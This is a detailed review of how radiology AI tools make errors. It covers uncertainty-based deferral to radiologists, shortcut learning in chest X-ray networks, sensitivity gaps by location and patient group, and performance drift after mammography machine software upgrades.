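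CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, also models the clinicians. It uses past cases, each with the tool's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis, to identify the score ranges in which clinicians were more reliable than the tool. It then defers new cases in those ranges to clinicians. On a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC had 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration, missed no more cancers and cut the clinical workload by 66%. Google DeepMind describes the settings as hypothetical, since no clinic used the system to make these decisions.

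CoDoC's results for tuberculosis show the limits of a rule based on the score alone. CoDoC improved specificity without losing sensitivity for three of five commercial chest X-ray tools. For the other two, no deferral rule using the score could have produced a significant improvement. If a tool gives the same score to images it reads well and images it reads badly, a rule based only on the score cannot separate them.

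Radiologists and AI tools can also be better at diagnosing different stages of a disease. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a paper on liver scarring, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the network was better at diagnosing early scarring. A rule for choosing between them reduced the number of scans a radiologist had to assess by 73.7–92.0%.

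Another option is to predict when a radiologist would disagree with the tool and hand back only those cases. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) tested this on records from a chest X-ray tool already in use, where radiologists disagreed with the tool 6.5% of the time on average. The expected reduction in workload was only 4.8%, and the approach depended on reducing the number of falsely predicted disagreements. Because the approach treats the radiologist's opinion as correct, it would not hand back a cancer that both the tool and the radiologist would miss.

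### A Dutch test of AI that decides only when confident

*AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*, published in *Radiology* in August 2025, is the most detailed test in breast screening of handing cases back to radiologists when the AI is uncertain. Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and four co-authors used 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women, carried out in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. The set included 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025).

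The system gave each examination a score from 1 to 100 and an uncertainty value. If the uncertainty was above a cut-off, two radiologists read the mammogram, whatever the score. Otherwise, recall depended on the score alone. The researchers tried eight uncertainty measures. They chose the cut-offs on half of the data and tested them on the other half. They aimed to send as few examinations as possible to radiologists without detecting fewer cancers or recalling more women than double reading did. The entropy of the mean output for the most suspicious region worked best.

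*AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a summary in a trade publication, also reports how the model performed under two simpler arrangements.

| Arrangement | Examinations radiologists read | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers detected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| AI decides when confident | 61.9% | 23.6 | 6.6 |
| AI alone | 0% | 52.8 | similar to double reading |
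| Radiologists read only the higher scores | 91.1% | similar to double reading | similar to double reading |

The differences between double reading and the hybrid were not statistically significant. The AI model was not especially strong by itself. AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammography, Practical Applications* reports that the model's sensitivity was only about 62% when the researchers matched its specificity to the radiologists'. Its AUC was 0.96 for the examinations it classed as certain and 0.87 for the others, so the uncertainty measure identified examinations that the model read better.

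The comparison with the last row of the table probably makes the uncertainty measure look somewhat better than it is. If radiologists read only the exams with higher scores, screening can miss cancers that double reading found but cannot find additional ones. The hybrid also lets the AI recall women, so a cancer it finds that way can make up for one it dismisses.

Cancer was about as common among the certain examinations (9.8 per 1,000) as among the uncertain ones (8.6 per 1,000), so "certain" did not mean "low risk". Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Pascal Baltzer called the AI output in the certain cases "consistently accurate". That is too generous, because at the radiologists' specificity the model missed 14.6% of the cancers in this group. Double reading missed 11.1%, a difference small enough to be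 due to chance.

Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on examinations where the model's uncertainty was high. Handing these examinations back still made sense, because the radiologists' sensitivity on them was higher than the model's. But they more often came from women with dense breasts and may take longer than average to read. The researchers did not measure reading time, so reading 38% fewer examinations may not reduce radiologists' workload by 38%.

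#### Where the uncertainty value comes from

RSNA gives the score and uncertainty value for each of three women whose cancer the radiologists found but the AI alone would have dismissed. The uncertainty values do not match the entropy of the scores.

| Score | Published uncertainty | Entropy of the score | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0.98 | 0.99 | uncertain |
| 40 | 0.86 | 0.97 | uncertain |
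| 30 | 0.57 | 0.88 | certain |

The two numbers come from different stages of the software, which marks suspicious regions, classifies each one, and then merges the results into a score for the whole examination. According to the trade summary, the researchers estimated uncertainty at the classification stage, where they expected most errors. An output of about 0.13 for the most suspicious region would give an entropy of 0.57, even though the score for the examination was 30.

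The word "mean" in the name of the 2025 study's measure probably refers to an average over repeated runs. This is an inference from the 2024 work of Verboom and colleagues, who averaged entropy over runs with layers dropped at random.

The system used the regional value, which counted the third woman's case as certain, and the AI would not have recalled her. If it had used the entropy of her examination score, her value would have been 0.88, higher than the 0.86 that sent another woman's mammogram to radiologists. The third woman was 52 and had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The first radiologist rated her mammogram normal, the second rated it suspicious, and she was recalled only after arbitration.

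#### From old mammograms to a working clinic

The study is retrospective. The researchers calculated what would have happened to women whose examinations radiologists had read years earlier, so no woman's care depended on the AI. Radiologists who know that the software has removed the easier cases may read the remaining ones differently, and a retrospective study can't detect this. All the images came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. The published figures also appear inconsistent, because 332 screen-detected cancers in 41,469 examinations is 8.0 per 1,000, not 6.7, and the press release does not explain the difference.

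Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers probably do not apply directly to other countries. In the United States, for instance, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. Her group is planning a prospective study, according to Allegretto. *The Screening Tomosynthesis Trial with Advanced Reader Methods (STREAM)* describes another planned trial, which will compare ways of reading three-dimensional screening mammograms with AI. The randomised MASAI trial has already tested AI triage in practice, but it used a risk score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram, not an uncertainty measure to decide whether any did.

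A reduction in recalls calculated from old images may not appear in the clinic. In the retrospective part of *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025), leaving the lowest-scoring 43.8% of examinations unread would have avoided 31.7% of the radiologists' recalls without missing a cancer. When radiologists worked with the AI in practice, 15 of 20 showed no significant change in their recall rates. These results measure different things, because in practice radiologists still decided whom to recall, but they show that a low score alone does not stop a radiologist from recalling a woman.

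Verboom also points out that the AI alone would have made 19% of the hybrid's recalls, and that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Radiologists could check those recalls with very little extra work, because they amount to about 4.5 examinations per 1,000 and would raise the share that radiologists read from 61.9% to about 62.4%. Women whose mammograms the AI alone classified as normal would still have no human reader.

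### Confident mistakes and unfamiliar images

Deferral protects patients only from errors that the uncertainty measure detects. If a network gives a mammogram with cancer an output of 0.01, the entropy is 0.08 and the case counts as certain. A cut-off strict enough to catch it would also send almost every normal mammogram to a radiologist, because most of those have low outputs too.

When software works in stages, its uncertainty measure may not cover the stage that fails. The Dutch system estimated uncertainty only for regions it had already marked. If the first stage failed to mark a cancer, the second stage did not classify it, and the system could dismiss the examination with low uncertainty based on a harmless spot elsewhere.

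All the methods described above can fail on unfamiliar images. A network can produce an extreme output, and therefore low entropy, for an image unlike any in its training data. Networks in an ensemble usually learn from the same images and can share the same mistake, as can repeated runs with dropout, which use a single network. A new scanner or a different group of patients breaks the exchangeability that the conformal guarantee depends on. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch unfamiliar images, but it can miss a change that leaves the network's internal values close to those for familiar ones.

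A programme can instead measure how many cancers its rule dismisses. *TRUST* (2026) proposes an exact binomial upper bound on the cancer rate among dismissed mammograms, which is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the number of cancers found. If follow-up finds no cancer among 3,000 dismissed women, the upper bound is 1 per 1,000 at 95% confidence. The bound requires complete follow-up, and it applies to women screened later only if they and their images resemble those in the test.

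In the Dutch study, the AI would have dismissed roughly 7,800 examinations in the test half, including one with a cancer that radiologists had found. At the same rate, a programme screening a million women a year would dismiss about 48 such cancers annually, with a 95% upper bound of about 230. One missed cancer in a retrospective test is too little evidence to choose between those figures. Some of the AI's own recalls might offset these missed cancers, while interval cancers would add to them.

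## Errors built into the model

Some of a tool's errors come from its training, so they are present when a hospital installs it. They tend to recur in the same kinds of image or patient, so a radiologist who knows the pattern can search more carefully where the tool is weak. Errors that begin later, for example after a scanner update, need different checks.

### Shortcut learning

Training adjusts a network to use anything in the image that helps predict the label, even if it is unrelated to disease. If most of the X-rays showing pneumonia come from one hospital, a marker found only on that hospital's images also predicts pneumonia. Relying on such clues is called shortcut learning. A network that does this can perform well on new images from the same hospitals and badly on images from elsewhere.

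*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows that a model can perform worse on images from a hospital system it was not trained on. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sites but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

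Even the AUC of 0.931 was misleading, because it was 0.805 for the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 for the NIH images alone. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861.

A network trained to tell the two hospitals apart correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from each. A metal token that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side was a strong clue, but most regions of the image were enough by themselves to identify the hospital.

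Zech and colleagues then trained networks on sets of 20,000 patients. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia in the training set | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at the NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

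The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on images from the hospitals they were trained on, and the worse they did on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, but the gap in the last row is too large to be due to chance.

A network trained on a single hospital's images can still learn to predict disease from where an X-ray was taken. At Mount Sinai, a network could identify every time whether a portable X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

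Shortcuts were even easier to learn in early work on COVID-19, when developers often took positive and negative images from separate sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way, with positive images mostly from scientific publications and websites and negative images from the NIH. The networks lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals.

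DeGrave and colleagues edited the images to find out which clues the networks used. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the networks predicted higher odds of COVID-19 for the image that received the marker typical of positive cases. Swapping random patches of the same size had a smaller effect. Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, probably because patients were positioned differently in the two sources.

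Testing at another hospital does not expose every shortcut. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network that recognises the patient's sex will be more accurate at both if it uses that clue. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise sex, and the direction of the X-ray beam, equally well in new collections of images.

#### Chest drains and current products

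A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so many training images that show a pneumothorax also show a drain. A network may learn to recognise the drain instead of the pneumothorax, which would be dangerous in an emergency department, where the patients who most need a diagnosis do not have a drain yet.

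*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites earlier work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, in which a network had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Newer research models have the same weakness. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained on X-rays and their written reports. Five recognised pneumothorax better when drains were present. The sixth was no better than chance at recognising it in a separate test.

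There is much less evidence about products on the market. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, evaluated Fujifilm's CXR-AID on X-rays of patients lying on their backs, with CT as the reference standard. Drains were about as common among the 76 pneumothoraces the software detected (45%) as among the 38 it missed (42%). This is mildly reassuring, because drains should have been more common among the detected cases if the software relied heavily on them. But a drain also removes air, making the pneumothorax smaller and harder to see, which could have hidden some reliance on drains.

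A more direct test would use equal numbers of images with and without pneumothorax and include drains in half the images in each group, so that a drain gives no information about the diagnosis. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses such test sets to evaluate a correction for the drain shortcut. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* instead excluded images with drains from its data. Its systems had AUCs above 0.94, but those figures do not cover patients who have drains.

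A model can also use one disease as a shortcut for predicting another. *RoentMod* (2025) describes software that adds a realistic abnormality to a normal X-ray. In every model tested, adding one disease changed the predicted probabilities of all the others. For example, adding excess fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for a hernia. Some of these links may be medically reasonable because certain diseases occur together, though the link between lung fluid and a hernia is harder to justify. The edits may also have changed more than intended.

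A radiologist might suspect a shortcut if the tool's mark lies on a tube, a letter or the edge of the image, or if several unrelated findings receive high scores together. Another sign is that the tool flags treated pneumothoraces but misses untreated ones. A mark in the right place is weaker evidence that the tool is working properly, because heatmaps, which colour the regions that most influenced the output, show only roughly what a network used. CXR-AID's heatmap does not show which of its three target findings the software has detected.

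### Weak areas behind a good average

A tool can have a high overall sensitivity and still miss half the cancers in one part of the lungs. Suppose it finds 950 of 1,000 lung cancers, and 100 of them lie beside the mediastinum, the central part of the chest that contains the heart and major blood vessels. If all 50 cancers it misses are among those 100, its sensitivity is 95% overall but 50% beside the mediastinum.

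| Location | Cancers | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the mediastinum | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Elsewhere | 900 | 900 | 0 | 100% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

This is the worst result that an overall sensitivity of 95% can hide in a tenth of cases, because every miss falls in that tenth. If S is the overall sensitivity and w is the group's share of all cases, the lowest possible sensitivity in the group is

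1 − (1 − S) / w

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In a group that makes up 5% of cases, a tool with 95% overall sensitivity could miss every cancer.

The difference between a tool's advertised average sensitivity and its sensitivity in a particular area matters when a radiologist sees something the tool has not marked. For example, a radiologist might notice a faint shadow beside the mediastinum and put the chance of cancer at 30%. If the tool had its advertised sensitivity of 95% there and a specificity of 90%, the absence of a mark would lower the chance to about 2%. If its true sensitivity there were 50%, the chance would fall only to about 19%. Both figures assume the tool's errors are unrelated to what made the radiologist suspicious. A radiologist who relied on the advertised average could dismiss a shadow that needed a CT scan.

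The area beside the mediastinum is a realistic example of where a tool may fail. The Royal College of Radiologists asks vendors to teach users where their software tends to fail. Its 2026 guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, mentions nodules (small round spots) in this area but gives no error rate. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* cites a sensitivity of 50–64% for lung cancers at the hila, where the airways and blood vessels enter the lungs. It also describes cancers in these central areas that software found before radiologists did. Normal structures overlap there on an X-ray, so radiologists struggle with the same images and may not catch what the tool misses.

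Other weak areas depend on the product. *Can Artificial Intelligence Replace Humans for Detecting Lung Tumors on Radiographs?* evaluated a Japanese product, EIRL X-ray Lung Nodule, on patients who had surgery to remove their tumours. The software found tumours in the lower part of the lungs less often than elsewhere. By contrast, *A Systematic Review*, which covers AI detection of lung nodules on chest X-rays, cites a study in which AI did well on nodules in the lower left lung that radiologists often miss. *Navigating the Spectrum* reports that the software it examined often missed pneumonia behind the heart and near the hila.

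#### Faint, small and awkwardly placed findings

Ground-glass nodules, which look like a faint haze on CT and can be an early form of cancer, are among the lung nodules that are difficult to detect. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a Critical Blind Spot*, tested two commercial tools on 150 nodules and measured overall sensitivities of 87% and 85%. Among the first 100 nodules, one tool missed 13, of which 12 were ground-glass, and the other missed 14, of which 11 were ground-glass.

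Liang and colleagues conclude that the tools have a blind spot at about −730 Hounsfield units, a density scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. Their evidence suggests that the tools are weaker at detecting faint nodules, but it doesn't establish the density at which detection begins to fail. They measured the density of the nodules the tools missed, but not of the ground-glass nodules the tools found. One tool's version label suggests that its software dates from 2019. Some of the misses may have been harmless, since ground-glass nodules of 5 mm or less often never grow.

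Both tools also missed nodules touching the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. Liang and colleagues suggest that the software first outlines the lung and then searches inside the outline, so it never examines a nodule touching the chest wall if the outline cuts it off. *Deep learning for the detection of benign and malignant pulmonary nodules* found a similar pattern in a research system, where solid nodules on or near the pleura made up 17 of 29 misses in one test set and 11 of 23 in another. These are counts of misses, so they would also be high if most nodules were near the pleura.

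Nakamura and colleagues measured CXR-AID's sensitivity at 97.4% for large pneumothoraces, with an air pocket more than 35 mm deep, and 44.9% for smaller ones. Sensitivity was 69.5% in the upper part of the lung and 37.5% in the lower part. The software also did worse if the patient was rotated. It is therefore much better at finding the pneumothoraces most likely to need a drain than at ruling out a pneumothorax, and a radiologist should check the lung bases carefully if the patient was imaged lying down.

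A tool that looks for several diseases can be excellent at detecting one and poor at detecting another. On chest X-rays from an emergency department, the software in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* had a sensitivity of 100% for fractures, which were rare, and 33.3% for lung nodules. The sensitivity reported for a single disease can also leave out difficult cases. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, radiologists could see only 55.4% of the CT-confirmed abnormalities on the X-ray, and the researchers calculated sensitivity from those alone. This is a fair way to judge X-ray software, but it gives little indication of how many patients have the disease when the software leaves their X-ray unmarked.

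Radiologists who switch products cannot assume that the weak areas will stay the same. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) reports that sensitivity for lung cancer ranged from 20.8% to 77.8% across products from seven manufacturers. The products often flagged different patients, according to EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models*. Different thresholds could explain much of the range in sensitivity, but if the products differed only in threshold, the more sensitive ones would flag nearly everyone the others flagged.

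A department can find a weak area by sorting the tool's known misses by location, size and type, and comparing them with the cases the tool found. Ten cases can reveal a severe weakness. If a tool finds five of ten cancers beside the mediastinum, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity there runs from about 19% to 81%, so an advertised sensitivity of 95% would be very unlikely to apply there.

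### Unequal errors by sex, age and ethnicity

In 2021, Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that chest X-ray networks more often wrongly labelled patients from under-served groups, including women and Black and Hispanic patients, as having no disease. If such a tool decided which patients wait, these errors would delay care for people who may already find it harder to get.

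Unequal errors have several possible causes. Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology*, emphasise training data that represent some groups poorly. They cite a US review that found the data for imaging AI between 2015 and 2019 came mostly from three states. Anatomy can also contribute. *Navigating the Spectrum* reports false alarms for pneumonia in younger patients with dense breast tissue, which casts a shadow over the lungs on an X-ray.

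More recent results are mixed. Sourget and colleagues compared AUCs for six diseases across patient groups in a US hospital collection. They found clear gaps between age groups and smaller gaps between sexes and races. Results for Asian patients and for those aged 18 to 25 varied widely, probably because few patients in those groups had each disease.

These results do not contradict the 2021 findings, because underdiagnosis depends on the threshold and the AUC does not. If a model ranks patients equally well within each sex but gives women consistently lower scores, the AUCs will be equal, but a single threshold will miss a larger share of women with the disease than of men with it.

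Sourget and colleagues also trained small programs to predict patients' sex, age and race from the models' internal values. The best type of program predicted sex with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.80. This shows that the information is available to the models but, as the researchers point out, not that the models use it when they diagnose disease.

Attempts to correct these biases have not produced a standard method. Stogiannos and colleagues recommend balancing the training data before a tool is used, or training it across several hospitals without moving patients' images between them. Training across hospitals helps only if their patients differ. Sourget and colleagues cite a comparison by Fay and colleagues in which the size of the gaps between groups depended on the method used to adapt a model to pneumonia. In Sourget and colleagues' own work, the internal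 differences between groups were spread thinly over many values, which suggests that deleting a few of them would not remove a bias.

Studies of marketed products often include too few patients to show whether accuracy differs between groups. In the CXR-AID study, the software detected 16 of 22 pneumothoraces in women and 60 of 92 in men. That difference could easily be due to chance, and a real difference could also go undetected in a sample this small.

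A hospital would have the same difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 90% and 80%, it would need about 200 patients with the disease in each group. In breast screening, where about 0.6% of women have cancer, that means screening roughly 33,000 women in each group. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore expects manufacturers to analyse bias on a large scale, and suggests that hospitals contribute to multi-centre studies. It advises departments to ask suppliers how their software performs by sex, age, ethnicity and deprivation.

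A radiologist is unlikely to recognise this kind of error from individual cases, because a missed cancer looks much the same whatever group the patient belongs to. A department may notice that radiologists correct the tool more often for one group than for another. That is a reason to investigate, but the disease could also be more common or harder to see in that group.

### Children and other patients outside the intended use

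Every medical device has an intended use, which defines its purpose and the patients it suits. Many imaging tools were trained mainly on images of adults. Children's anatomy and diseases differ, so these tools may be less accurate for children, and their confidence scores do not reflect this.

The American College of Radiology raised the problem with the FDA in a 2021 open letter. In 2022 it publicly warned about an AI tool that had failed to detect bleeding inside a child's skull. The Royal College of Radiologists recounts the warning in its 2026 guidance and cites a 2025 study by Kelly and colleagues, who found that suitability for children was unclear for 41% of devices. Stogiannos and colleagues add that manufacturers often do not publish the intended-use statement. A hospital may therefore have to ask the vendor, and the Royal College advises it to get the vendor's written confirmation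 of which patients the tool was trained and validated for.

The College illustrates the danger with a hypothetical scenario. A general hospital uses an AI tool to triage CT head scans. A child with a brain bleed is scanned, but the tool isn't designed for children and doesn't prioritise the scan. The radiographer notices the abnormality but says nothing, assuming the tool will flag it. Adult and child scans share one list, and the radiologist reaches the child's scan several hours later.

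In this scenario, the tool has removed a safeguard that worked before, because without the tool the radiographer would probably have phoned the radiologist. The staff also took the lack of a flag to mean that the scan could wait, when it meant only that the tool had not properly assessed the child's scan. A worklist that displayed "not assessed" for such scans would show staff the difference.

The hypothetical department keeps the tool for adults and automatically moves every child's head scan to the top of the list. This is sensible because it does not depend on the tool or on anyone remembering its limits. Adults may wait slightly longer, but a general hospital is likely to scan far fewer children than adults. The College also recommends that radiographers report critical findings directly to a radiologist.

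The official intended use can also include adults for whom no evidence exists. Stogiannos and colleagues cite work showing that earlier brain surgery affects the accuracy of tools that read head scans. Studies often exclude such patients. Liang and colleagues, for instance, left out people with previous lung cancer or chest surgery, severe diffuse lung disease or large collections of fluid around the lungs. The sensitivities of 87% and 85% therefore do not apply to those patients, many of whom have regular chest scans.

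## Errors that appear after installation

A hospital can test an AI tool on its own past images, choose a suitable threshold, and find a few years later that the tool performs much worse, although nobody has changed its code. The test covered the scanners, patients and definitions of disease that the hospital had at the time, and all of these change. A change that alters the tool's performance is called drift. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists patient demographics, imaging hardware, diagnostic criteria and reporting standards among the causes of drift. Updates to the tool can also change its results, and a fault in the hospital's IT can stop images from reaching the tool.

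### A software upgrade on mammography machines

The best-documented case comes from the breast screening service in Grampian, in north-east Scotland. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial mammography tool, on 55,916 examinations performed between April 2016 and March 2019. The service had already read these examinations, so Mia's results did not affect anyone's care. Mia gives each examination a value from 0 to 1 and recommends recall if the value reaches a threshold. Its developer had trained it on images from several manufacturers' machines but had never evaluated it on the model used in Grampian, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions.

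At the developer's preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the service recalled 5.0%. Its AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the mammograms well, but the threshold was far too low for these images. The developer calculated a local threshold of 0.2938 from Grampian examinations with known outcomes.

Mia's monthly recall rate at the local threshold jumped on four machines, at different times. Each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8, with no change to Mia itself.

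| Machine software | Mia, monthly recall rate | First human reader, monthly recall rate | Threshold the developer then set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.7 | 8.3–13.2% | 3.8–6.9% | 0.2712 |
| Version 1.8 | 23.8–38.6% | 2.5–7.9% | 0.4319 |

The staggered dates are strong evidence that the upgrade was the cause, because a change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time. The human readers coped well with the new images. The first reader's sensitivity was 85.4% before the upgrade and 87.9% after it, and specificity was 95.1% before and 95.6% after.

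With a separate threshold for each software version, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of the women in the test data, compared with 5.4% for the first reader. Mia's rate was still above the UK limit of 9%, although that limit applies to the final decision after double reading and arbitration. Mia would have found 277 of the 303 cancers detected at screening, while the first reader found 261. It would also have recalled 47 of the 138 women who later had interval cancers.

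Few women with cancer had been screened since the upgrade, so the researchers had to give the developer 35 extra cancer cases to set the new threshold. A service with Grampian's detection rate of about 8 cancers per 1,000 women would have to screen more than 4,000 women to find 35 cancers.

After the upgrade, the tool's recall rate at the local threshold tripled, from about a tenth to about a third. At the preset threshold, the rate was nearly 50% over the whole period. The Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 guidance mistakenly combines these findings, saying that the recall rate of a tool already in use tripled to nearly 50% after the upgrade. A hospital would discover the high rate at the preset threshold in any local test before installation, but the increase after the upgrade would appear only once the tool had passed.

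### Why a fixed threshold fails

A mammography machine processes each image before anyone sees it, for example by sharpening edges and adjusting contrast to suit the human eye. The network calculates its score from the processed image, so an upgrade that changes the processing can raise or lower the scores of women with and without cancer.

Suppose the scores of healthy women follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If t is the threshold, the share of healthy women whom the tool flags is

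1 − Φ((t − μ) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the mean flags 10% of healthy women. If an upgrade raises every score by 0.8 standard deviations, the threshold is only 0.48 above the new mean, and the tool flags 32%. The table adds women with cancer, whose scores have the same spread but an average 2.5 standard deviations higher.

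| Change in every score | Healthy women flagged | Women with cancer flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 89% |
| Up 0.8 standard deviations | 32% | 98% |
| Down 0.8 standard deviations | 2% | 66% |

The AUC is about 0.96 in all three rows, because the order of the scores stays the same. Moving the threshold by the same 0.8 standard deviations would restore the original results.

The downward shift is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement. Radiologists would see far fewer false alarms, but the share of cancers the tool misses would rise from 11% to 34%. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* describes a similar case, in which the tool rarely flagged images from Philips machines. At the common threshold, its sensitivity was 65.7% on those images and 90.5% on images from Siemens and GE machines. The study compared machines rather than following one over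 time, but a hospital that replaced a Siemens machine with a Philips one could see a similar drop in sensitivity.

A threshold of 16, chosen for the Philips machines alone, raised sensitivity on them to only 77.1%, though this estimate is imprecise because it is based on 35 cancers. The researchers concluded that some machines might need more than a new threshold, and that hospitals might have to stop using the tool with those machines. If a machine's images make cancers harder for the network to distinguish from healthy tissue, no threshold can restore the original accuracy.

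### How often equipment changes

Upgrades like the one in Grampian are routine. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected settings from 498 UK mammography machines of seven models. Between January 2023 and February 2024, each model had two to seven software versions in use. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard X-ray dose and others 150%, which changes the amount of image noise. The audit also tracked 26 Hologic machines in one region from 2011 to 2024 and found two to six software versions in use at once.

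Mackenzie and colleagues measured how often the equipment differs, but they did not run an AI tool on the images, so their audit does not show how often the differences would affect an AI tool's results. They warn that manufacturers' notes on an upgrade may be incomplete and that a hospital sometimes cannot reverse the upgrade.

Google's mammography system also faced changed conditions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports how it performed at 12 London screening sites in 2023–24, using a threshold set on images from around 2016. The system did not influence care. It would have recalled 11.3% of women in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. Its AUC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as on the older images.

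The researchers found the problem after about two weeks because they had planned to review recall rates. They wanted the system to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. A new threshold achieved this in one service (6.7% against 4.7%) but not in the other (10% against 4.7%). Kelly and colleagues attribute the drift partly to newer machines. In their older images, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Grampian, and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

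Grampian allowed no further changes to its machines' hardware or software during its next evaluation, which used a newer version of Mia from February to October 2023 (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). The developer had recommended setting new thresholds first, but time and governance constraints prevented this. Mia recalled 14.6% of women, slightly more than the 13.0% in the earlier data. A service could hardly keep its equipment frozen for as long as it uses the tool.

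There is little evidence on how long drift goes unnoticed in ordinary use. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports that hospitals commonly do not monitor radiology tools after installing them. Where monitoring exists, it often depends on informal feedback, occasional audits or incident reports, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), by a Mayo Clinic team that has put 17 of its own algorithms into use, reports finding few published accounts of practical experience. Staff would probably notice a tripled recall rate quickly because of the extra work. A fall in the scores could go unnoticed until missed cancers caused symptoms or appeared at the next screening round, which in the UK is three years later.

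### Changes in patients and in the definition of disease

A tool's results can also change when the hospital receives different patients. If family doctors begin referring people with milder symptoms for chest X-rays, the disease becomes rarer among those scanned and the tool's PPV falls. Sensitivity may fall too, because milder disease is often harder to see.

Such changes happen without any new referral policy. Routine double reading in Grampian found 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the 2016–19 data and 9.7 per 1,000 in 2023. De Vries and colleagues suggest that cancer rates may simply vary, or that delays during the COVID-19 pandemic lengthened the gap between screens. The readers may also have been more careful because they knew about the study.

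A different mix of patients can also change how the tool compares with human readers. In the older UK images, Google's system recalled more women overall than the first reader did (6.5% against 5.5%). Among women attending for the first time, who have no earlier mammograms for comparison, it recalled fewer (7.1% against 11.8%). If a service screened many more first-time attendees, the gap between the overall recall rates would shrink or reverse, even though neither the tool nor the reader had changed.

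A change in what counts as disease can also turn correct results into errors. Suppose a tool was trained to flag lung nodules of 4 mm or more, and a new guideline recommends follow-up only for those of 6 mm or more. The images, the patients and the tool's output stay the same, but flags on nodules between 4 and 6 mm now count as false alarms. Retraining or a new size limit could fix this, but a higher score threshold might not, because a small nodule can have a high score.

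The choice of reference standard can change measured accuracy just as much. Google's system had a sensitivity of 54.1% when the researchers counted all cancers diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram, and 91.3% when they counted only those found at that screening. A department that switched definitions between two audits could mistake the difference for drift. It could also see false drift if it judges a tool against its radiologists and they become more cautious about recalling women. Kelly and colleagues found that human readers had become more specific since 2016, which widened the gap between their recall rates and the system's.

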